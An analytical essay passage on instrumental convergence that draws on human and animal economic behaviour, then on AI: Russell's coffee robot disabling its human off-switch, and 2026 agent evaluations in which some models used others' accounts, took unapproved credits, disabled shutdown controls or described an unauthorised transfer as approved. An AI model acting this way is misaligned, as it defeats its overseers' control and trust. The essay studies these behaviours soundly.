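Another criticism is that wanting something for its own sake needn't be a leftover instinct or the result of conditioning. The philosopher Walsh (2006) objects that Lea and Webley's division between money as a tool and money as a drug leaves out rational attitudes to money that aren't about its uses. Such an attitude is hard to imagine towards banknotes but easy to imagine towards knowledge. A historian may conclude, after careful thought, that understanding the past is part of what makes life worthwhile, even if natural selection gave her the curiosity that led her to history.

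### Planning how to satisfy a drive

Even if the desire for status is an evolved drive, people plan how to satisfy it. In studies that Anderson and colleagues review, people gave more to their group when others could see what they gave. When asked how they tried to win a supervisor's respect, Americans were more likely to describe showing competence, and Latin Americans to describe being warm and helpful. People prompted to think about status overestimated their skills in areas that would impress the group, such as teamwork in a business setting, but not in athletics or art.

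If people seek money mainly to satisfy a shared desire for status, the human case for instrumental convergence is weaker. But status doesn't always require keeping wealth. In one university research group, members' standing depended on technical skill, not income. In the potlatch, a ceremony of peoples on the Pacific coast of North America, chiefs competed for prestige by giving their possessions away. A chief still had to acquire things before giving them away, but for a different reason from a family saving for a new roof.

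## How can consistent choices come from a patchwork of motives?

A person who wants respect usually also wants comfort, love, sleep, amusement and a good life for their children, and few of these wants derive from any of the others. People's choices often fit together almost as well as if they had only one aim, even though their motives are a patchwork of separate final goals that can conflict.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the patchwork as a by-product of natural selection. Selection favours genes only for how well they spread, but it gave animals separate rewards for activities such as eating, building nests and scaring off rivals. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding.

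He thought a creature could in principle exist with reproduction as its only aim. It would eat because it knew that starving animals don't reproduce, and it would give up sweets as soon as they harmed it. But selection can't redesign a whole brain at once. The essay offers no data, and its figure of a thousand is rhetorical, but his account fits the evidence that people want status, acceptance and knowledge separately.

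### What consistency requires

Economists call a person's choices consistent if they could all come from maximising one stable ranking of outcomes. They test this with revealed preference, which infers people's preferences from what they buy at different prices. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes her choice at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals that she strictly prefers her choice, since she could have bought the other and had money left over.

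The generalised axiom of revealed preference is a rule for consistent choices. If a chain of purchases shows that a shopper likes basket A at least as much as basket B, she must never buy B when A is cheaper. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices obeys this rule exactly when a single ranking of baskets, with more always better, could have produced all of them.

Suppose a woman buys tins of soup and beans. In week 1 soup costs 1 and beans cost 2. In week 2 the prices are swapped. She buys basket A in week 1 and basket B in week 2.

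| | Basket A: 2 soup, 4 beans | Basket B: 4 soup, 2 beans |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in week 1 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Cost in week 2 | 8 | 10 (bought) |

In week 1 she buys basket A even though B would have cost her 2 less, so she seems to prefer A. In week 2 she buys B even though A would have cost her 2 less, so she seems to prefer the reverse. No single ranking of the baskets fits both choices.

A trader who starts with a basket A in stock could profit from this. In week 1 the trader sells her A for 10 and buys B for 8. In week 2 the trader sells her B for 10 and buys A for 8. The trader then has basket A again, plus a profit of 4. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use this profit to measure how badly someone breaks the rule. For a person who buys basket *x* at prices *p* and basket *x*′ at prices *p*′, it is

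*p* · (*x* − *x*′) + *p*′ · (*x*′ − *x*).

Here that is (10 − 8) + (10 − 8) = 4, or 20% of the 20 she spends.

Afriat's own measure, the efficiency index, allows for some waste. Suppose that turning down a basket counts as evidence of her preferences only if the basket cost less than 80% of what she spent. Her two choices then don't contradict each other, so she scores 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency.

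### Several motives, one ranking

Under Afriat's theorem, a ranking can combine any number of motives from any source. Suppose the woman now spends 4 a week on soup for herself and 4 on beans for her son. She buys basket B in week 1 and basket A in week 2. Each week the other basket would have cost 10, more than the 8 she spent, so her choices don't conflict. Over the two weeks she gets the same twelve tins as before for 16 instead of 20.

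She loses money only if the balance between her two motives shifts, so that she thinks mostly of her son in week 1 and mostly of herself in week 2. Echenique and colleagues show that someone who uses one ranking for some purchases and another for the rest can lose money even when prices change very little. The loss grows with the difference between what she would buy under each ranking. Consistency therefore requires a stable balance between motives, and a simple habit such as splitting the money equally is enough.

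Breaking the rule isn't always a mistake, either. If the son was home only in week 1, the woman had a good reason to buy more beans then, even at the higher price. The test counts this change in her needs as a contradiction because it assumes her ranking stays the same.

### How consistent are people?

Children are fairly consistent by the age of 11. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) asked schoolchildren and university students to choose a bundle of crisp bags and juice boxes from each of 11 lists. Participants knew they would get one of the bundles they picked. The table compares them with simulated people whose random choices were weighted by how often real participants picked each bundle.

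| Group | Average number of violations | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 years old | 4.3 | 26% |
| About 11 years old | 2.1 | 62% |
| University students | 2.0 | 65% |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 2% |

Among the 11-year-olds, those with better maths scores weren't significantly more consistent, though the researchers had scores for only 37 children. The test was easy and used two familiar goods, so a harder one might show a difference between children and adults.

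Harbaugh and colleagues had first tried the experiment on economics lecturers and graduate students, who knew the theory. Most chose extreme bundles because they knew this would keep their choices consistent. They said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. People can therefore score well for consistency while partly ignoring what they want.

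In the best-known study of adults, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), 1,182 Dutch participants divided points between two accounts 25 times, at different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. They scored 0.88 on average for consistency, which means that their budgets would have to shrink by about 12% to remove every contradiction in their choices. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher, and a standard deviation increase in the score went with 15% to 19% more household wealth.

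The link between the consistency score and wealth barely changed when Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes over several years. They concluded that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. The main analysis covered only 517 households, and people who have money to manage may get more practice at such choices.

Someone with a foolish aim can also get a perfect score for consistency. For example, a person who always puts every point into the same account will often pick the one that pays less, although both are equally likely to pay out. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each decision with the accounts swapped, since a sensible person shouldn't care which account is which. The average score then fell to 0.73.

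Later evidence casts doubt on a general ability to choose consistently. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test to 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and examined two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. Average consistency scores were about 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one did not predict their score in the other. Scores were moderately related across tasks within the experiments and only weakly related across foods in the supermarket.

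In a stricter test, Chen, Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's choices many times and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. About 77% of people clearly passed in the experiment, but only 23% did in their supermarket shopping. If the same person can choose consistently between bets but not between groceries, the link with wealth may reflect skill with financial choices in particular.

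American shoppers also break the rule, but not by much. Echenique and colleagues studied the food purchases of 494 households between 1991 and 1993 and found that 396 contradicted themselves at least once. A trader could have extracted about 6% of a typical household's food spending, or roughly $13 a month. Errors in the recorded prices, mainly from coupons, could explain losses this small. But the test was weak. When simulated shoppers chose at random, only three or four of the 494 households broke the rule, so the 98 real households that passed may not have been especially rational.

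### Monkeys with money

Animals can also pass simple versions of the test. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to exchange metal discs for food. Three monkeys each had 12 discs to spend on apple and either grapes or jelly, at one disc per piece. The researchers then halved the price of apple and cut the monkeys' budgets to nine or ten discs, so that each could still afford roughly what it had bought before. All three bought more apple, as consistency requires.

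One of the monkeys spent half its discs on apple both before and after the price change, like the woman who always splits her money between soup and beans. It may have had a stable taste for both foods, or it may have ignored the prices. The other two clearly responded, raising the share of discs they spent on apple from 47% to 69% and from 42% to 64%. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos point out that a single price change is an easy test that even many kinds of random choice can pass.

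The monkeys were less sensible in a later experiment. One experimenter showed them one piece of apple and half the time added another. A second experimenter showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both therefore gave one or two pieces with equal odds, but the monkeys chose the first experimenter 71% of the time. Evidently, monkeys can respond consistently to prices and still be biased by how an offer looks.

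Harbaugh and colleagues cite experiments in which 87% of rats and 81% of pigeons took less of a food when getting it took more lever presses, even though the experimenters had allowed them extra presses to make up for it. Rats presumably don't make long-range plans, so choosing consistently when some goods become harder to get doesn't seem to require them. People's consistent spending is therefore poor evidence that they have thought about what their money is ultimately for.

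### Why many ends make money more useful

A person with many motives can have a stronger reason to want money than a person with one. Kreps's theorem links a preference for flexibility to uncertainty about future tastes, and a person with many motives has more to be uncertain about.

Take the woman who might want either medicine or a train ticket tomorrow, and give her more possible needs. Suppose she has *n* ends, each equally likely to matter most tomorrow, and each needs a different item. The right item is worth 10 to her and any other is worth 2. An item she buys today is worth, on average,

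10/*n* + 2(*n* − 1)/*n* = 2 + 8/*n*.

Enough cash to buy any one item tomorrow is worth 10, so the advantage of cash is 8 − 8/*n*.

| Number of possible ends | Value of an item bought today | Advantage of cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 |

A person with one fixed end and a known way to reach it gains nothing from holding cash and might as well buy what they need today. Each additional end makes holding cash more useful, though by less each time. The same reasoning applies to other generic means. A friend who would help in any crisis is worth more to someone who could face many kinds of crisis, and a general education is worth more to someone who may change careers.

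People with several goals are also less likely to run out of uses for money. Someone who has just bought a house but wants to travel, help a sister and learn the cello still has a use for the next $1,000.

The argument depends on people not knowing which goal will matter next. A man who knows that he will need a coat in May and a dentist in June can pay for both now instead of keeping a reserve. A person with only one goal may also need a reserve if the way to reach it is uncertain. A climber who cares only about one mountain, for example, doesn't know whether a storm will destroy the tent or a fall will injure an ankle. If a single goal has no limit, such as owning as many paintings as possible, the person may want more money than someone with a dozen modest goals.

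If the argument is right, people who are sure of what they want should put more of their wealth into things that serve only that goal, such as land or specialised tools. A devoted farmer who has put all his savings into land fits this prediction, but so does a farmer who has to own land because nobody will rent him any. None of the consistency tests measured how many ends people had, so the argument rests mainly on theory.

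A patchwork of motives complicates using people as evidence for instrumental convergence. People may want money partly because each person has many different ends, and the thesis doesn't assume such variety. An agent with one settled aim might want resources just as much but have less reason to keep them in a flexible form such as money.

### Trades people refuse

Money is useful for many ends only if people will exchange it for the things they want. In 1997, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote about taboo trade-offs, exchanges that people find offensive even to consider, such as selling a child. In a later experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million to save a boy's life or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved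 the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking longer.

Refusing to trade certain things for money needn't be inconsistent. Someone who would never sell a child's health for any sum has a stable ranking with the child's health at the top. Money is still useful to that parent, who may spend everything they have on an operation for the child. Taboos mostly restrict how people are willing to get money, and can leave them wanting it more.

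Conflicts between a person's present and later preferences are a more serious limit. Suppose a man would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Today he might pay $2 to swap a claim to the $100 for a claim to the $110. A month later he might pay another $2 to swap back. He ends up with the $100 he would have had anyway, less $4 in fees.

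A patchwork of motives can make cash both more useful and more tempting to spend. People who know they give in to temptation may therefore prefer to have fewer options. They might lock their savings in a pension that they can't touch until they are 60, or at least set a mental budget. Kreps's theorem assumes that people never prefer a smaller menu, so it doesn't describe someone who would pay to have dessert taken off the menu.

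People's ends also compete for the same time. Suppose an hour of overtime pays $20, and a woman's only interest is restoring a boat. If $20 worth of paint is worth 5 to her and an hour of sanding is worth 4, she should work the overtime. If she also has a daughter, and an evening hour with her is worth 8, she should go home, even though she now has more uses for $20. Each new end can raise the value of both money and the time it takes to earn it. Money can free up some time, by paying a cleaner for example, but she can't hire someone to enjoy the evening with her daughter for her. Patchwork motives therefore give stronger support to the claim that money is useful than to the claim that people will pursue it.

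### Do inconsistent people have to change?

The common argument that agents must become consistent because inconsistent ones keep losing money is less convincing for people than it sounds. Echenique and colleagues treat their devious trader as a fictional character and take no position on whether such traders would drive inconsistent people out of the market. A real shopper could notice the pattern or stop dealing with the trader.

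Philosophers have also questioned the theory behind the argument. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that, contrary to a popular claim, no theorems show that agents must act as if they maximise expected utility or else risk choosing something worse than they could have had. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to Thornley, the money-pump arguments for this claim depend on extra assumptions that may be false.

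One disputed requirement is completeness, which means that a person can always rank two options or count them as equally good. Someone with a patchwork of motives may not be able to do this. Suppose a woman can't rank nursing against music as a career, even after a small cut in nursing pay. She might give up nursing for music, then give up music for nursing at the lower pay, and end up worse off than when she started. Thornley answers that she can avoid this, without deciding which career is better, by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

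Tarsney also doubts that losses would force agents to maximise expected utility, and cites the philosopher Adam Bales as another critic. Even if they are right, it still isn't sensible to keep paying fees only to end up back where you started.

A person without a complete ranking of their goals can still have a good reason to want money. A woman who can't choose between nursing and music can see that another $1,000 would help her with either.

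## What do people tell us about artificial agents?

People with very different aims want money, influence, knowledge and allies. Whether artificial agents would want them too depends on why people do. If people want these things because they are useful, a machine with almost any goal may have the same reason to want them. But natural selection may instead have given people a taste for them, which a machine that never evolved may not share.

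### Intelligence without ambition

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued for the evolutionary explanation in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They thought people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our primate ancestors used their intelligence to gain rank. They argued that intelligence no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do, and that AI systems have no survival instinct because they didn't have to survive natural selection.

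LeCun and Zador looked at other intelligent animals and concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador added that even among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

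The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal seek rank, since the two sexes are presumably about equally clever. But they also fit the idea that animals seek rank where it is useful, because male elephants gain mates through rank. LeCun and Zador gave no data for their remark about humans, and even if the remark is true, it is consistent with the instrumental convergence thesis. A brilliant mathematician may find power useful and still avoid it, because running a department takes time away from mathematics.

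LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and the argument that followed is recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that power and survival help with almost any goal, so a machine needs no urge to dominate to seek them. He argued that a machine trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it can't make money when it is off.

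The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a simpler example, a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a 1% chance that a person nearby will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time if it leaves the person alone and 100% of the time if it presses the button. Because only the coffee is rewarded, pressing the button is best however small the risk of being switched off, even if the robot feels no hatred or fear of death.

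LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that its designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. Zador pointed out that a real robot would risk retaliation. Russell replied that people already give powerful systems bad objectives, and gave Facebook as an example. LeCun had just said that Facebook no longer tried to maximise clicks.

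By this point they were mostly arguing about whether designers can choose safe goals, not about whether a machine needs an evolved urge to seek power. LeCun accepted that people acquire instrumental goals, such as not stealing because they want to avoid punishment. He thought such goals were much weaker than built-in ones, and cited the orangutans again. Human behaviour only partly supports this claim, since many people spend decades in jobs they would leave if the pay stopped.

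In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody had identified the right question. He thought the debaters should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best option, given a particular environment and some beliefs about which goals the agent might have.

### People are a poor sample of possible minds

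It is hard to estimate that probability from human behaviour because people are not a random sample of possible agents. All humans share ancestors, need food and sleep, and depend on other people as children. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky, who imagines a map of all possible minds on which humanity fills only "a tiny little circle".

The number of people makes little difference. If every pair of *n* observations has the same correlation *ρ*, an average taken over them is only as informative as an average over

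*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. With 8 billion people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. Nobody knows the right figure for human goals, but even a weak resemblance between people makes billions of them worth far fewer independent cases. A monk who keeps knowledge and patrons while giving up money may therefore be more informative than another million people who want a pay rise.

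Artificial agents aren't a random sample of possible agents either. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but grants that a system trained for some task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else. Today's language models also learn from a great deal of human writing, so people may be a better guide to them than Yudkowsky's map suggests. But this also makes the models less useful as an independent test of the thesis, since a model that gathers resources may be imitating people who do.

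### Why few people want to rule the world

Most people want some money, but that is very different from wanting to take over. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but would not rob a bank. He argues that predictions of an AI catastrophe need a much stronger premise than the usual instrumental convergence thesis. This premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue something so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Human behavior doesn't support this premise. Very few people seek power over all of humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find the idea unappealing.

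People's reasons for restraint may not apply to a machine. Thorstad says he doesn't rob banks because he cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Many humans share these final goals, but an artificial agent might lack them. People also have limited abilities and many rivals. A Hadza man who tried to rule his camp could expect to be shot with a poisoned arrow, but an agent that could outwit everyone around it would have less to fear.

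Thorstad answers part of this by pointing out that language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. Gallow responds more generally to the claim that power would cost a superintelligence very little, arguing that a cost is something an agent doesn't want. Anyone who makes this claim is therefore already assuming something about what the agent wants.

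In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of results. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals will more likely than not prefer the first. But most real choices involve giving up one ability to get another, and then the agent's preference depends on its goals.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent can either rule one out, which leaves the other two equally likely, or favour one, which gives that outcome a 60% chance and the others 20% each. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

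| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two of the three outcomes | 100% | 80% |
| Likes only one | 50% | 60% |

An agent that is easy to please does better with the power to prevent things, while one that is hard to please does better with the power to promote them. Tarsney used a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

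The difficulty disappears if an agent could gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because hardly any other position could be better, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already excellent or pursuing it has very serious downsides. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and trying is risky, he thinks the thesis may have little predictive value.

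Nearly all the evidence about people comes from a world in which none of them could take over. People's modest ambitions are therefore weak evidence that an agent able to take over would hold back, though they are no evidence that it would try.

### Goals chosen at random

Gallow takes Yudkowsky's map literally and imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires. Sia gives each way the world could go a random value, unrelated to the value of any other. Gallow proves that in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so it has no general tendency to stay alive or gather resources. But Gallow also finds that Sia tends to prefer options with more predictable results, to keep its present desires, and to choose options that leave it more choices later.

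To see how the last bias works, suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, Sia takes the first only if it likes that one best, which has a probability of one in five, so it waits 80% of the time. With 100 prizes, it waits 99% of the time. Sia is much like the woman who keeps cash until she knows whether she needs medicine or a train ticket.

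An agent can have a bias towards later choices without wishing to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia will probably play. Almost no human would, because people value nearly any future in which they are alive above death. Sia's desires have no such pattern. A reader of Gallow's online draft objected that an agent's attitudes to similar futures ought to be related.

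Thorstad objects to counting options for a different reason. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better to keep more options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents should then choose Dreamland. Either designers have an easy way to contain dangerous agents, or the number of options is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

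Another reader objected that Gallow's models leave out the central idea of instrumental convergence, which is getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later. The reader proposed a world lasting a million steps, in which an agent can spend the early steps gaining technology and resources, and expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that his proofs cover every decision, including this one. He said that more of Sia's possible plans would begin by gathering resources, which favours that start, but that those plans would also be less predictable, which counts against it. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

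This leaves open the case that matters most for the comparison with people, since people save and go to school to prepare for later goals. Preparation also often makes a person's future more predictable, as savings do for someone who might lose their job. If the same is true of artificial agents, Gallow's two biases would sometimes favor the same choice.

### What current AI models do

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI models seek such means when they work as agents. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks on a simulated computer system, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. It could reduce the service's costs and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts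 involved using someone else's account or disabling controls that were about to shut the system down.

They ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in total. The table shows how often models took the shortcut in six of the versions, each with 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure available | 1.9% |
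| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The rate across all versions was 5.1%, which includes some runs where the rules allowed the shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 16.7% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 17.3%. No other model took it in more than 6.5% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

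The fall from 8.1% to 0.5% suggests that the models took the shortcut as a means to an end, because they almost never took it when it was useless. On a similar test, by contrast, some of Gidseg's participants paid for power over points that were worth nothing. But the researchers set the models' tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of what the models would do with goals of their own.

Models differed most when the official procedure failed. When the budget task was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from a different team. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs without a reminder of the policy and in 4 of 18 with one. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer research is therefore weak evidence of how a model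 would act.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their results alone don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence that models were planning against their users. The sampling problem applies here too, since all ten models probably learned from much of the same human writing.

In a later test, *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including gathering resources and hiding their actions. After correcting for scoring errors, they estimated similarly low rates, between 0% and about 5% depending on the model. The test caught every case when they told models to seek power, so it was probably not just missing the behaviour. Other problems were more common, including resistance to changes in a model's goals, which Gallow found the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

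The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies and rates the evidence from both weak. One tested 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way for a model to protect its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given without caring about survival. Neither study tested for slower behaviour, such as gathering resources well before a threat appears.

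None of these tests is designed to find out whether a model wants power for its own sake. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes two tests to separate this from seeking power as a means, much as Bartling and colleagues separated the value of control from its benefits. One gives models multiple-choice questions about power in situations with no obvious task, so that power can't be a means to finishing one. The other gives a model a task and checks whether it seeks power along the way. But a model gives up nothing by choosing power on a questionnaire, just as people gave up nothing in the surveys of human wants.
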